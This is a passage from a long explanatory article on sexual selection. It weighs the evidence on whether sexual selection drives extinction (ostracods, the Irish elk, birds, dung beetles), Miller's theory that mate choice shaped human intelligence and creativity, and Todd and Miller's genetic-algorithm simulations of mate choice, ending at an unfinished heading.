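Widespread species survived longer and families had different extinction rates, but the best models took both into account. Replacing the sex difference with overall shell size and shape made the best model much worse. Fossils from central Alabama, several hundred kilometres away, gave similar results, although they come from the same period and region. Nobody knows the evolutionary tree of these species, which remains a weakness. Close relatives may share both high male investment and some other trait that made them vulnerable, so there may be far fewer than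 93 independent cases.

The study is also not about ornaments. Martins and colleagues report no sign that living male cytheroids use shell shape to attract females or fight rivals. The males seem to invest in sperm competition, which uses up resources and may harm females. *Sexual conflict as a constraint on asexual reproduction* notes that male ostracods clasp females in elaborate ways, and that what looks like female acceptance could be coercion. If so, females may have borne some of the harm from male competition, as in Kokko and Brooks's route to evolutionary suicide, but this still needs testing.

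Martins and colleagues found little evidence that species with high male investment split into new species more often, which could have offset their extinctions. In *Shifts In Sexual Dimorphism Across a Mass Extinction In Ostracods*, Martins, Hunt and colleagues (2020) found less male investment after the end-Cretaceous mass extinction than before it. However, species with very low investment declined too, and most of the shift came from evolutionary change within surviving genera, so the study is weaker evidence that high male investment itself caused extinction.

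### Did antlers doom the Irish elk?

The Irish elk was a giant deer whose males grew antlers weighing up to 40 kg. Some early biologists believed that an inner evolutionary trend had driven the antlers to a fatal size. In a modern version of this idea, the cause is sexual selection, and National Geographic's *The Allure of Big Antlers* describes this version as "sexually selected suicide".

In the 1970s, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould concluded that the Irish elk's antlers were about as large as expected for a deer of its size. *Antler Allometry, the Irish Elk and Gould Revisited* (Tsuboi, Kopperud and colleagues, 2024) corrected this using 568 museum specimens from 57 species and subspecies. The Irish elk's antlers had an average volume of 25.5 litres, about twice that of the largest-antlered moose in the sample. They were larger than expected when compared with the group of deer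 Gould had used, but not when compared with the whole deer family. Antler size has also often evolved independently of body size, so Tsuboi and colleagues reject the idea that a large body forced the Irish elk to have huge antlers. This makes sexual selection a more likely explanation for the antlers' size, but doesn't show that the antlers caused the species' extinction.

The most detailed argument that the antlers contributed to the Irish elk's extinction is nutritional. In *Antler growth and extinction of Irish elk*, Moen, Pastor and Cohen (1999) simulated how a stag would obtain the 7.6 kg of calcium and 3.8 kg of phosphorus in his antlers. His summer food did not supply enough, so he had to take about 7% of the calcium and 10% of the phosphorus from his own skeleton and replace them later. Moen and colleagues argue that this became harder when a cold period, the Younger Dryas, turned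 the vegetation into tundra. They suggest that the deer could not adapt to both scarce food, which favoured smaller antlers, and competition for mates, which favoured larger ones.

Their comparison with moose weakens the argument. A moose takes 5% of its antler calcium and 9% of its antler phosphorus from its skeleton, nearly as much as the elk, and moose are not extinct. In the simulation, the cold-period elk used up to 81% of its available calcium reserve and the moose up to 39%, but the elk had almost refilled its reserve by the time its antlers were complete. The real elk may have been worse off, because the simulated food contained more minerals than tundra plants do. But antlers and skeletons both became smaller during the cold period, so antler size was not fixed. Poor food alone could have caused the shrinkage, without any evolution.

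The extinction date is a bigger problem. Moen and colleagues linked the extinction to the Younger Dryas cold period because they believed the species had died out about 10,600 years ago. *Pleistocene to Holocene extinction dynamics in giant deer and woolly mammoth* later showed that it had survived in western Siberia until about 7,700 years ago. The cold period can therefore explain only why the deer disappeared from places such as Ireland. The Natural History Museum suggests that the last population died out because the climate warmed and forest replaced the open country where the deer grazed. Expanding human settlements may also have contributed, although there is very little evidence that people hunted the deer.

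Moen and colleagues also modelled only males, while the number of calves depends mainly on females. For antlers to have caused the extinction, so many stags must have died that females went unmated, or stags must have eaten food that females needed. Kokko and Brooks mention the second possibility, but only as one that theory cannot rule out. O'Driscoll Worman and Kimbrell (2008), in *Getting to the hart of the matter*, also questioned the antler explanation, with a model comparing the Irish elk with the wapiti, a large living deer. The antlers may have made bad conditions worse for stags, but a single extinction with several possible causes is poor evidence for a general rule.

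### Birds, horned mammals and dung beetles

Comparisons of many living species don't depend on a single case, but their results conflict. A 1995 study that Kokko and Brooks review found that, among birds people introduced to Oahu and Tahiti, species whose males and females differed in colour more often failed to establish themselves. The risk of failure also rose with the number of species already introduced, which may mean that these birds compete poorly with other species. Later work found similar patterns in birds brought to New Zealand and in beetles. But a study of European birds found no relation between plumage differences between the sexes and recent changes in population size.

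Morrow and Pitcher, in *Sexual selection and the risk of extinction in birds*, compared 1,030 species and found that neither mating system nor differences between the sexes in size or colour predicted whether a species was threatened. Threatened species did tend to have larger testes, a sign of stronger sperm competition. This agrees with the evidence from ostracods, where males seem to have invested in sperm rather than display. Among mammals, Martins and colleagues cite one study in which large horns were associated with a higher risk of extinction in antelopes and their relatives, and another that found no link between sexual selection and extinction risk in mammals generally.

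Jonathan Parrett and colleagues (2019) found the opposite pattern in dung beetles. They compared species in Borneo across habitats ranging from intact forest to oil palm plantations. Species whose males have horns, which they use to fight over females, were more likely to persist in the disturbed habitats. The result fits the idea that competition for mates helps populations adapt, but the study doesn't show that adaptation was the reason. Horned species may also differ from hornless ones in diet or heat tolerance.

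### Why the comparisons disagree

Most of these studies estimate sexual selection from differences between males and females, which can have other causes. Predators may keep nesting females dull, as Wallace argued, even if females don't choose mates by colour. Conversely, a bird species whose sexes look alike may have intense sperm competition. Other factors can also create a false association between sexual selection and extinction. Large mammals often have bigger differences between the sexes and breed slowly, which makes it harder for them to recover from losses. Hunters may prefer animals with large horns, and people may have released colourful birds in smaller numbers.

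The studies also measure different outcomes. Introducing a bird to an island tests whether a few animals can found a population in an unfamiliar place. A local extinction may be temporary if the species can return from nearby. Threat status mostly reflects recent human pressures, such as habitat loss. At the highest extinction rate estimated for the ostracods, a species would have only about a 1 in 16,000 chance of dying out in a given century. At that rate, fewer than one extinction would be expected among 1,030 species over a thousand years. A trait could therefore greatly shorten the life of a species over geological time and still have no visible effect on which birds are threatened today.

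The laboratory results may be consistent with the fossils because the beetle experiment limited the harm that sexual selection could do. Flour-beetle families with a history of strong sexual selection survived inbreeding longer, but the researchers chose the pairs in that test, so males no longer competed for mates and a few males could not father most of the young. The families kept the genetic benefit of past competition without the disadvantages of ongoing competition. During the earlier generations, the researchers had also kept the number of adults constant, so the populations could not shrink even if males harmed females. Wild ostracods would have been exposed to these harms throughout. Strong sexual selection may also weaken immunity, as it did on average in Cally and colleagues' analysis, and this would do more harm in the wild than in a clean vial.

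Population size may explain some of the other differences, but it doesn't easily explain the ostracods. Species common enough to leave fossils in many samples probably had large populations, and Martínez-Ruiz and Knell's model usually predicts that sexual selection helps large populations. Either the harm from sexual selection outweighed the benefit of faster adaptation in these ostracods, or an unmeasured trait associated with high male investment made them more likely to die out.

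## Human and animal studies: did mate choice shape intelligence and creativity?

Fossil skulls show that the human brain roughly tripled in size over more than two million years. Researchers can't tell from skulls, as they can from ostracod shells, how much either sex invested in mating, so explanations based on mate choice rest on evidence from living people and other animals. The American psychologist Geoffrey Miller made the best-known case for sexual selection in *The Mating Mind* (2000). He argued that our ancestors preferred partners who were clever, funny, articulate and inventive, and that much of the human mind evolved as a courtship display.

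The brain uses a great deal of energy, and some of its abilities, such as composing music or inventing puns, have no clear value for survival. In *Intelligence can be detected but is not found attractive*, Driebe, Sidari and colleagues (2021) say that Miller's theory is meant to explain this surplus of intelligence.

Miller proposed two versions of the theory. In the early 1990s he suggested that the brain had grown through runaway sexual selection. Inventiveness and a preference for inventive mates would have reinforced each other, even if inventiveness was otherwise useless.

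By 2000 Miller doubted that runaway could explain most of the brain's growth. A runaway is fast and can go in either direction, whereas the brain kept growing for a very long time. Runaway should also have made men's and women's minds very different. He therefore relied mainly on a second idea, an application of genic capture in which art, humour and language advertise genetic quality. About 84% of human genes are active in the brain, so harmful mutations almost anywhere in the genome could impair it. A person who is consistently witty probably carries few of these mutations.

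### What each version predicts

Runaway selection works best when some males attract many females, because the attractive sons of choosy mothers then have many more offspring. If women did the choosing and large brains otherwise reduced survival or reproduction, selection would have favoured smaller brains in women, who did not need large ones to attract mates. Genes shared between the sexes would only have slowed this change.

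If couples instead stay together and both partners choose, an attractive person gains a better partner rather than more partners. This is an advantage only if some partners are better than others, for example because they are healthier or more fertile. Mutual choice therefore fits more easily with the second version.

| | Runaway | Advertising genetic quality |
|---|---|---|
| Sex differences | Large, if women do most of the choosing | Small, if both sexes choose long-term partners |
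| Heritability | Ability and preference both vary genetically while the process lasts | Ability keeps varying, because mutations keep arising in many genes |
| Condition | Creative people need not be healthier | Creative people carry fewer harmful mutations and are in better condition |
| Mating success | Creative people gain more mates | Creative people gain more mates or better ones |

Both versions predict that creative people do well in courtship, so evidence that they do cannot distinguish between the two. It also cannot confirm that the brain grew for courtship, because intelligence may have evolved for other reasons and people may then have chosen intelligent partners because intelligence is useful. Finding that creative people do no better in courtship would be more informative, because it would count against both versions.

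### What people say they want

In surveys, people from many cultures rank intelligence and humour among the most desirable traits in an ideal partner. Creativity also rates fairly highly. *Evolution of Artistic and Athletic Propensities* reports that "artistic-intelligent" ranked third among the factors in married couples' preferences, behind "kind and considerate" and "socially exciting". It accounted for 4.5% of the variance, compared with 16% and 6.9% for the other two. However, variance measures how much people's answers differed, not how strongly they wanted the trait, so a trait that everyone wanted equally would account for none of it.

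Other studies describe or show an imaginary suitor. According to *Creating beauty*, creativity can compensate for a less attractive face when people judge possible partners. Women are more likely to accept a friend request from a man whose profile picture shows him with a guitar. These experiments show that information about creativity can affect a judgement, but the researchers made sure that participants noticed it. On a real date, people have to judge for themselves how clever or creative someone is, while also seeing his face and hearing his voice.

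Driebe and colleagues cite research in which people's preferences for an ideal partner did not closely match their attraction to the individuals they met, so stated ideals are a poor guide to actual attraction. A better test is to measure people's intelligence first and then see whether others find the more intelligent ones more attractive.

### Does measured intelligence attract?

An early study of this kind found that women were more attracted to men who scored higher on an intelligence test. But it included only 15 men, so one or two who were both clever and charming could have produced the result.

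Driebe and colleagues gave eight intelligence tests to 88 German men aged 19 to 31. They then photographed the men and filmed them reading vowels aloud, reading difficult newspaper headlines, miming a word, and trying to make the experimenter laugh within 30 seconds. Separate groups of women, 179 in all, rated the men's intelligence, funniness, physical attractiveness or appeal as partners. Some women rated the same man's appeal repeatedly as they watched more of his footage. If these women valued intelligence, the headline readings should have raised clever men's ratings more than less clever men's.

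The women could detect intelligence to some extent, as their average rating of a man's intelligence correlated at 0.34 with his test results. But the more intelligent men had slightly less sexual appeal, and hearing the headlines did not help them. The estimated extra gain in appeal was 0.01 for each unit of intelligence (95% interval −0.02 to 0.04). Funnier men were more appealing but not more intelligent. The correlation between measured intelligence and rated funniness was −0.14, which is not statistically significant.

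In a second study, 763 Australian psychology students went on three-minute speed dates and rated each partner straight after the date. They took a 20-word vocabulary test after the last date. The table shows how strongly three measures predicted a person's appeal, which the students rated from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Effect on appeal | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary score | −0.01 | −0.07 to 0.04 |
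| Intelligence, as rated by the date | 0.30 | 0.26 to 0.34 |
| Funniness, as rated by the date | 0.41 | 0.38 to 0.45 |

People who seemed intelligent were therefore appealing, while people with large vocabularies were not. One possible reason is a halo effect, in which people assume an attractive person also has other good qualities. *Perceived Intelligence Is Associated with Measured Intelligence in Men but Not Women* found a very strong halo in ratings of 80 photographed faces. Perceived intelligence correlated with attractiveness at 0.90 for women's faces and 0.50 for men's. Speed dates run by a team at the University of Graz gave much the same result as the Australian ones. In PsyPost's *Intelligence and emotional competence appear to have little influence*, the Graz researchers suggest that appearing smart may matter more than being smart.

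The speed-dating result is weaker evidence against Miller than it looks, because the students were poor judges of intelligence. A higher vocabulary score raised the date's rating of a student's intelligence by only 0.08. If each unit of rated intelligence added 0.30 to appeal, the higher score would have raised appeal by only about 0.02 (0.08 × 0.30), which is within the confidence interval, so the study could have missed a real preference for intelligence. The German study is stronger evidence against him, because the women there judged intelligence more accurately and still did not prefer it.

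Driebe and colleagues argue that if intelligence signalled good genes, it should attract people even at a first meeting and for a brief affair, because a brief partner provides nothing but genes. They think people value intelligence later in a relationship, for direct benefits such as a partner's income and health. Miller's theory could still hold if our ancestors mostly chose partners they had known for years. They would have had far more evidence of each other's wit than a half-minute joke provides, and nobody has run a comparable test on old acquaintances. All the participants could also read, and the Australians were university students, so the studies do not rule out that people mainly avoid very low intelligence.

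### Counting the partners of artists

If creativity is a display, creative people should have had more mates. Nettle and Clegg (2005), in *Schizotypy, creativity and mating success in humans*, tested this with questionnaires from 425 British adults, some recruited through an art magazine and poetry organisations. Participants described themselves as non-producers of art or poetry (241), hobbyists (57), serious producers (60) or professionals (67). They also reported their number of partners since age 18, on an eight-step scale from none to more than twenty.

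Serious and professional artists reported more partners than hobbyists and non-producers, and the pattern did not differ significantly between men and women. Creative activity was unrelated to how much of their adult life people had spent in a steady relationship or how many children they had.

Nettle and Clegg also measured schizotypy, a set of personality traits associated with vulnerability to schizophrenia. One of these traits, a tendency towards unusual perceptions and magical thinking, predicted creative activity with a standardised coefficient of 0.28. Creative activity predicted the number of partners with a coefficient of 0.15. The trait's effect on the number of partners through creative activity was therefore only 0.28 × 0.15, or about 0.04 standard deviations per standard deviation of the trait.

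The study does not show that the art attracted the partners. Artists may meet more people, keep different hours or care less about convention. Impulsive people also tended to have more partners whether or not they made art. Clegg, Nettle and Miell (2011) reduced this problem by comparing 236 visual artists with each other. The more successful men had had more partners than the less successful ones, but success made no such difference among the women. This fits better with Miller's expectation that men gain more from display. But success can also bring money and status, and women may have been responding to those.

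The evidence on intelligence itself is less favourable. Driebe and colleagues cite a study, co-written by Miller, in which verbal intelligence had a correlation of 0.23 with a measure of number of mates in women, but only 0.05 in men. In the UK Biobank, a large medical database, genes associated with reasoning ability tend to go with fewer sexual partners in men, with a genetic correlation of −0.18. The correlation for women is an insignificant 0.07. If women had been choosing clever men for brief affairs, both sets of figures should have been higher for men than for women.

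### Music in 11,543 twins

Darwin thought that music began in courtship. In *Did sexual selection shape human music*, Mosing, Verweij and colleagues (2014) tested this idea on Swedish twins, which allowed them to study inheritance as well as mating success. The sample was 11,543 twins born between 1959 and 1985, according to Pacific Standard's *Musicians May Not Have Better Sex Lives After All*. The twins took musical aptitude tests covering pitch, melody and rhythm, and rated their own musical achievement on a seven-point scale, from no involvement in music to major recognition as a professional.

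Men with higher musical achievement had more children, as the theory predicts. All the other links between music and mating were not statistically significant or were opposite to the prediction. Men and women with more musical aptitude first had sex at a later age, and musical people were less interested in short-term relationships.

The one favourable result was also small. Men's musical achievement had a correlation of about 0.12 with their number of children, so differences in achievement accounted for between 1% and 2% of the variation in family size. Mosing and colleagues divided this correlation into parts due to genes (0.14), shared upbringing (−0.01) and everything else (−0.01). The genetic part was not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether this association would have spread genes for music.

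Twins also make it possible to test whether musical ability indicates genetic quality. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half. If identical twins resemble each other more, genes probably contribute to the trait. In the same way, if one twin's musical aptitude predicts the other twin's IQ better in identical pairs, some genes probably affect both. The main estimates were:

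| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Heritability of musical aptitude | 38% | 51% |
| Heritability of musical achievement | 57% | 9% |
| Genetic correlation between aptitude and IQ | 0.56 | 0.31 |

Musical aptitude thus varies genetically, as both versions of Miller's theory require, and shares some of its genetic basis with intelligence, as the second version predicts. But the shared genes need not be harmful mutations that affect condition in general. Remembering a melody and solving a reasoning problem both take attention and memory, so genes for those abilities would produce the same correlation. In men, aptitude did not correlate significantly with height, another of the study's measures of genetic quality.

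Pacific Standard quotes two defences of the theory from the research team. Musicians may attract better partners rather than more of them, and music may be a sign of a good parent, because practising takes discipline. In the second case, music would signal a direct benefit to a partner instead of good genes. A third defence is that contraception has weakened the link between sex and children, so neither the number of partners nor the number of children reliably measures what would have counted as success in the past.

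### Are clever people in better condition?

Better evidence on harmful mutations comes from inbreeding, which exposes the effects of recessive ones in people as it does in bulb mites. Joshi, Esko and colleagues (2015), in *Directional dominance on stature and cognition in diverse human populations*, found that people whose parents were more closely related tended to be shorter and to score lower on tests of general cognitive ability. Some harmful recessive mutations therefore seem to reduce intelligence. Miller's second version requires this, but the finding does not distinguish it from other explanations, because inbreeding also harms traits that nobody looks for in a partner, and we would expect the same result if intelligence had evolved for finding food.

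Psychologists have often used bodily symmetry as a sign of good condition, on the theory that parasites and mutations disturb growth. Davis and Arnocky report a review of 40 meta-analyses in which the effects of asymmetry were very small and about 20% of the findings could be due to publication bias. A correlation between creativity and symmetry would therefore be weak evidence that creative people have good genes.

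Nettle and Clegg suggest that people in good condition may be able to turn unusual experiences into art, while people in poor condition become ill. Poets and artists score as high as schizophrenia patients on unusual experiences and impulsiveness, but lower on social withdrawal and lack of enjoyment. Their idea would explain why risk factors for schizophrenia include infections and complications before birth. It remains a conjecture because the study did not measure physical condition.

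### Do human preferences vary genetically?

Runaway also requires genetic variation in the preference. Twin research suggests that people's stated mate preferences are partly heritable. *Heritability of preferences for multiple cues of mate quality in humans* (2012) used rankings by more than 4,000 twins, most of them women. *Creating beauty* cites evidence from female twins that preferences for creativity and intelligence have a heritable basis.

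Data on people's actual partners show a different pattern. In *Variation in human mate choice*, Zietsch, Verweij and colleagues (2011) compared more than 20,000 twins, partners and parents. If genes influenced choice, the partners of identical twins should have resembled each other more than the partners of fraternal twins did. For traits including height, education, income and personality, the genetic influence on choice was close to zero, although people did tend to resemble their own partners.

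Both results can be true, because people don't always get the partner they want. A woman may rank intelligence first but marry a man who is available and likes her. The second result matters more for runaway, because a preference that does not change who mates with whom cannot become associated with the trait it favours. However, as with the breeding experiments, finding no such variation today does not rule out a past runaway.

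### Bowerbirds and budgerigars

Animal studies avoid questionnaires and contraception. The male satin bowerbird of Australia builds a bower, a structure of sticks that he decorates with blue feathers and other objects, and females visit several bowers before mating. Males dislike red objects and remove them. Keagy, Savard and Borgia (2009), in *Male satin bowerbird problem-solving ability predicts mating success*, used this dislike to test problem-solving in two ways. In one test, they put red objects under a clear cover that the male had to remove. In the other, they fixed a red object to the ground, so he could only cover it with leaves or other material. The best problem-solvers also mated most often, according to Discover's *For Australian Bowerbirds, Smart Is Sexy*.

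The females had no reason to have seen how well males handled the plastic covers, so if they chose cleverness, they must have detected it in something else, such as the bower or the dance. Keagy's thesis, *Cognitive Performance and the Evolution of Multiple Behavioral Display Traits*, reports that cognitive performance also affects the quality of behavioural displays, which would give females a way to detect it. Energy or experience could also make a male better at both puzzles and courtship. The result may not extend even to other bowerbirds, because a 2013 study of the spotted bowerbird found no correlation between performance on such tasks and mating success.

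An experiment with budgerigars came closer to showing cause and effect. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the researchers used 18 males and 9 females in the problem-solving group, and 16 males and 8 females as controls. They first established which of two males a female preferred. They then trained the other male to open food containers and let her watch him succeed while her favourite failed. Afterwards, females in this group shifted their preference towards the trained males. Leiden University's *Female budgerigars like smart males* (2019) points out that food can be hard to obtain in the Australian outback, where females who prefer skilled males might help the skill to spread.

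Two commentators replied that the females had not tried the containers themselves, and so may not have recognised that opening them required cleverness. The females might have taken the male's success as a sign of strength. Camacho-Alpízar, Griffin and Guillette object, in *Are cognitive abilities under selection by female choice*, that problem-solving is too uncertain a measure of cognition to support conclusions about its evolution. An animal may open a box because it is persistent or unafraid of new objects, not because it understands how the box works.

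The successful males also differed from the others mainly in their training, which doesn't change the genes they pass on. The females' response would still select for intelligence if cleverer males usually learned more such skills. But a female budgerigar depends on her mate to feed her while she sits on the eggs, so direct benefits easily explain a preference for males who can get food. The experiment supports the idea that females value a useful skill, but not that cleverness is attractive because it is a display.

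### Miller's replies to his critics

The most obvious objection to a theory modelled on the peacock is that men's and women's minds are similar. Men's brains are about a tenth larger on average, but so are many other parts of their bodies. In tests of melody, tuning and beat taken by more than 550,000 people from 208 countries, men and women differed by at most 0.11 standard deviations, and neither sex was consistently better.

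Miller replied that both sexes choose when they form long relationships, that the sexes share most of the genes involved, and that judging a display takes much the same abilities as producing one. The third point gives a reason why sexual selection on a mental display should differ from selection on feathers, since a listener needs a large vocabulary to appreciate one, whereas a peahen can assess a train without having one herself. These replies weaken the theory's predictive power, though. Natural selection for useful intelligence would also make the sexes similar, so similarity no longer favours either explanation.

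Miller still expected men to put more effort into display. Experiments reviewed in *Evolution of Artistic and Athletic Propensities* give this some support. Thinking about mating made men more creative whether they imagined a short or a long relationship. It made women more creative only when they imagined a long relationship with a high-quality partner. But people can adjust their effort in this way for many reasons, including what their culture expects of men and women.

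Arranged marriage is a different problem, because a suitor's songs may have little influence if parents decide. In *Evolutionary history of hunter-gatherer marriage practices*, Walker, Hill and colleagues (2011) reconstructed past marriage customs from the customs and genetic relationships of living hunter-gatherers. They inferred that arranged marriage goes back at least to the first modern human migrations out of Africa, but the evidence for earlier times was unclear because several African hunter-gatherer peoples marry by courtship. They also inferred that few men had several wives, which would have limited how much an attractive man could gain.

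Most of the growth in brain size came before those migrations, so arranged marriage does not refute Miller's account. Parents may also prefer a clever son-in-law, and people do not always obey their parents when choosing a partner. But a father who wants a competent provider for his grandchildren is choosing a direct benefit and would have little reason to favour wit for its own sake.

The last major objection is that intelligence is useful every day, for tracking animals, preparing food, raising children and forming alliances. Miller answered that the brain grew long before the technology that makes its benefits so obvious, and that other species would have gained from the same abilities but did not evolve them. Stone tools are a poor record of what people knew about plants, seasons or each other, which weakens the first point. The second point applies to mate choice as well, since many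 animals choose their mates but have not evolved language.

### Brain growth without courtship

In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (2018), Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner calculated which uses of intelligence would make up for the energy a brain consumes. In their model, a female obtains energy by using skills that depend on her brain. She divides that energy between growing and maintaining her brain, her reproductive tissues and the rest of her body. Selection favours the pattern of growth that gives her the most offspring over her life. The researchers then varied the mix of problems she faced to find which mix produced a brain and body of human size.

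The best match was a mix of 60% ecological problems, such as finding food alone, 30% cooperation against nature, and 10% competition between groups. Competition between individuals appeared unimportant. Cooperation tended to reduce brain size, since individuals could rely partly on the brains of others. This result counts against the popular idea that people evolved large brains mainly to outwit their companions.

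González-Forero's later model, in *Evolutionary–developmental dynamics of hominin brain size* (2024), simulated the evolution of brain and body size in several human ancestors and relatives. It reproduced the increase in brain size without direct selection for larger brains. Selection acted on fertility, and brains grew larger because brain size was genetically correlated with the number of egg-bearing follicles that mature late in development. This correlation arose when individuals faced a difficult environment and could keep learning, apparently with the help of a culture that accumulates knowledge. This is indirect selection, as in Fisher's process, but it involves no mate preference.

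These models show that mate choice is not needed to explain a large brain. They do not rule out an effect of mate choice, because they follow females and leave out courtship. They also explain only the brain's size, not how people use it. Even if the brain evolved for finding food, mate choice could later have produced a taste for music, or music could be a by-product of abilities that evolved for other purposes.

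### New proposals for language and eye colour

Two papers from 2025 apply sexual selection to other human traits. Both are proposals that still need independent tests.

Worden (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Language*, suggests that language evolved partly as a display of the ability to read other people's minds. In this account, people first used gestures and simple exchanges to show that they understood each other's intentions, and speech came later. Worden argues that sexual selection explains why language is so much faster and more expressive than survival seems to require, and why only humans have it, because sexual selection often produces extreme traits unique to one species. The argument is suggestive, but elaborate and unusual traits such as the elephant's trunk can be explained without mate choice. Worden cites Lande's model in support, although the ornament in that model can be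 completely uninformative. A display of mind-reading ability would be informative, so the proposal is closer to Miller's second version than to runaway.

Eye colour is a better candidate for an arbitrary trait. Bressan (2025), in *Why humans evolved blue eyes*, notes that blue eyes come from a single mutation more than 14,000 years ago. The blue-eye version of the gene now makes up 70 to 95% of copies in northern Europe, although pale eyes protect the retina less well from sunlight. She proposes a "double runaway", in which people who like blue eyes both choose blue-eyed partners and invest more in blue-eyed children, so the preference and the colour become associated in two ways. She compares the result to a greenbeard gene, as Veller and colleagues did for Fisher's process in general.

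Bressan's main evidence is that light-eyed people prefer light-eyed faces more than dark-eyed people do. A simple liking for similar partners doesn't explain this, because dark-eyed people did not prefer dark eyes. Daughters of light-eyed fathers and sons of light-eyed mothers also prefer light eyes, and Bressan thinks they more likely learn this preference from the parent than inherit it. She argues that a learned preference would have the same effect as an inherited one, since it also passes from one generation to the next.

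Bressan rejects two rival explanations. The first is that pale eyes let in more light and so protect people from winter depression, but she says there is no sign that people with winter depression have fewer children. The second is that rare colours attract attention. If so, brown eyes should have gained the advantage once they became rare, yet all the northern European hunter-gatherers from 8,000 years ago whose eye colour is known had blue eyes.

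Mate choice cannot easily explain how the blue-eye mutation first spread, because a person needs two copies of it to have blue eyes. If 1% of the copies of the gene in a population are the blue version and people mate at random, only 1 person in 10,000 has blue eyes, and almost every blue copy is carried by someone with brown eyes. At 20%, 1 person in 25 has blue eyes. Chance, or mating between relatives in small groups, would therefore have had to make the mutation fairly common before a preference for blue eyes could do much to spread it.

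## Computer simulations of mate choice

Chance may have made blue eyes common enough for people to start choosing them, but Lande's and Kirkpatrick's equations leave chance out because they describe averages in very large populations. A simulation can include chance by following each individual. It gives every animal a genome, pairs the animals by some rule of choice, and recombines and mutates their genes to make the next generation. In a population of 100, a preference can then vanish because its few carriers happen to leave no young.

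Simulations can also handle more complicated animals, including the ones that choose mates. Drossel, in *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics*, notes that models usually include anything more complicated than asexual reproduction or random mating only if they have a simple fitness landscape (the fitness assigned to each possible genome). The Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography summarises a 1992 study, *Evolution of Communication in Artificial Organisms*, in which neural networks controlled the animals. Females could see and make sounds, while males were blind but could hear. Starting from random networks, the animals evolved signals that helped them find each other, and separate dialects that hindered interbreeding.

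A simulation can produce a pattern without the process that is supposed to explain it. In *Fisher's run-away sexual selection process*, Frean describes an informal simulation of 100 creatures, each with a favourite mating place and a tolerance for other places. Each female mated with the nearest male, and no place was better than another, yet the creatures came to favour similar places. Frean compares this to the Fisher process. But in such a small population, everyone descends from a few recent ancestors, so the favourites would cluster even under random mating. A control run with random mating would have shown how much of the clustering was due to choice.

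### Populations that wander

In the 1990s, researchers in artificial life, who write programs that imitate living systems, used simulations to study whether mate choice makes evolution more inventive. Todd and Miller, in *Biodiversity through sexual selection*, modified a genetic algorithm, a program that searches for good designs by mutation, recombination and selection. This is the same Miller who later wrote *The Mating Mind*. Their individuals have two traits, such as size and colour, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Their first simulation works like this:

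1. Create 100 individuals in the centre of the scale. Each has two genes for its traits, two for the direction of its preference, one for how far the preference reaches and one for pickiness.
2. Pick a mother and a father at random. There are no fixed sexes, so any individual can play either part.
3. Find the mother's ideal mate. Start from the traits of one of her own parents and move away in the direction and by the distance that her genes specify.
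4. Calculate how likely she is to accept the father. The probability is highest if he matches her ideal and falls steadily to zero as he differs from it. Do the same for him, but use the traits of one of his parents as his ideal.
5. Multiply the two probabilities and draw a random number to decide whether they mate. If they don't, try another father, and give up on the mother after 500 failures.
6. If they mate, produce two young by recombining the parents' genes, and mutate each binary digit with a probability of 1%.
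7. Stop after 50 matings and replace the old generation with the 100 young.

Suppose a mother whose parent had a size of 0.50 prefers a size of 0.52 and finds such a mate. If her daughter uses his size as her starting point, the daughter will prefer 0.54, even if she inherits exactly her mother's preference genes. Preferences therefore rise with the size of males in the previous generation, much as female crickets become choosier after hearing attractive songs.

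Todd and Miller ran five populations for 1,000 generations with no differences in survival. The average individual moved rapidly across the space, in long straight stretches with unpredictable turns. As a control, they removed step 3, so that mothers also preferred mates who resembled a parent. The average then drifted slowly around the centre.

The control shows that preferences for something beyond the parent caused the wandering. But Todd and Miller kept these preferences from disappearing by setting a minimum distance of 0.02 between the parent and the ideal. They also kept everyone picky so that individuals who would mate with anyone could not evolve. In Lande's model, the preference gradually disappears if choosing reduces fitness even slightly. The simulation therefore shows the effects of such preferences only on the assumption that they last.

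### Mate choice as a way off a local optimum

Genetic algorithms often get stuck on a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse, although a better design exists further away. Miller proposed in 1994 that engineers could use mate choice to help the algorithms escape. Ordinary selection removes the intermediate designs, but mate choice could preserve them if extra matings outweighed their lower survival, just as it can preserve an ornament that reduces survival.

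Genetic drift can also move a population off a peak, but Todd and Miller expect mate choice to do so more often because a shared preference keeps pushing the population in one direction. They also expect mate choice to keep selection strong when all designs score about equally well, and to produce courtship traits that later turn out to have a practical use. They present these benefits as hypotheses and invite other researchers to investigate them.

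Their own test used a landscape with one peak in the centre. With natural selection alone, populations gathered at the peak wherever they started. With directional preferences added, a population left the peak for long periods during a run of 3,000 generations. They plotted only this run, and the landscape had no better peak. They say a wandering population would come across a stronger peak if there were one, but would usually leave that peak too. An engineer would therefore have to save the best design found during the run.

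Escaping from a peak also doesn't make the method efficient. The program created 300,000 individuals over 3,000 generations, whereas a grid search at intervals of 0.02 could have covered the same two-trait space in about 2,600 trials. With ten traits, the same grid would need about 10¹⁷ trials, which is impractical, but a wandering population would also be far less likely to find a better peak by chance. A fair comparison would give mate choice the same number of trials as simpler ways of escaping a peak, such as a higher mutation rate or repeated fresh starts.

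### Populations that split

A population that splits can search several regions at once. When Todd and Miller let individuals prefer mates who resembled a parent or themselves, populations moved slowly but often split into two groups that did not interbreed, though the groups often drifted back together. With directional preferences, populations rarely split, because the shared preference moved everyone in the same direction.

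To get both effects, Todd and Miller made mutations change traits and preferences more slowly, kept the ideal close to the parent, and kept individuals very picky. In a run of 1,000 generations, groups split and moved apart fairly quickly, though they often rejoined. Populations can therefore split without a geographical barrier or separate ecological niches. *A MODEL OF SYMPATRIC SPECIATION BY SEXUAL SELECTION* (1995) reaches a similar conclusion. But Todd and Miller adjusted the settings until splitting occurred, so their result doesn't show how often it happens in nature. Nothing in their model protects a small group from disappearing by chance, and with room for only 100 individuals, one group can grow only if another shrinks.

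As evidence from nature, Todd and Miller point out that most described species are animals or flowering plants. In many of these species, an animal's choice of a mate or of a flower to pollinate affects reproduction. But animals and flowering plants differ from fungi and bacteria in many other ways, and Todd and Miller acknowledge that these groups are often easier to find and classify.

### Songs that surprise the listener

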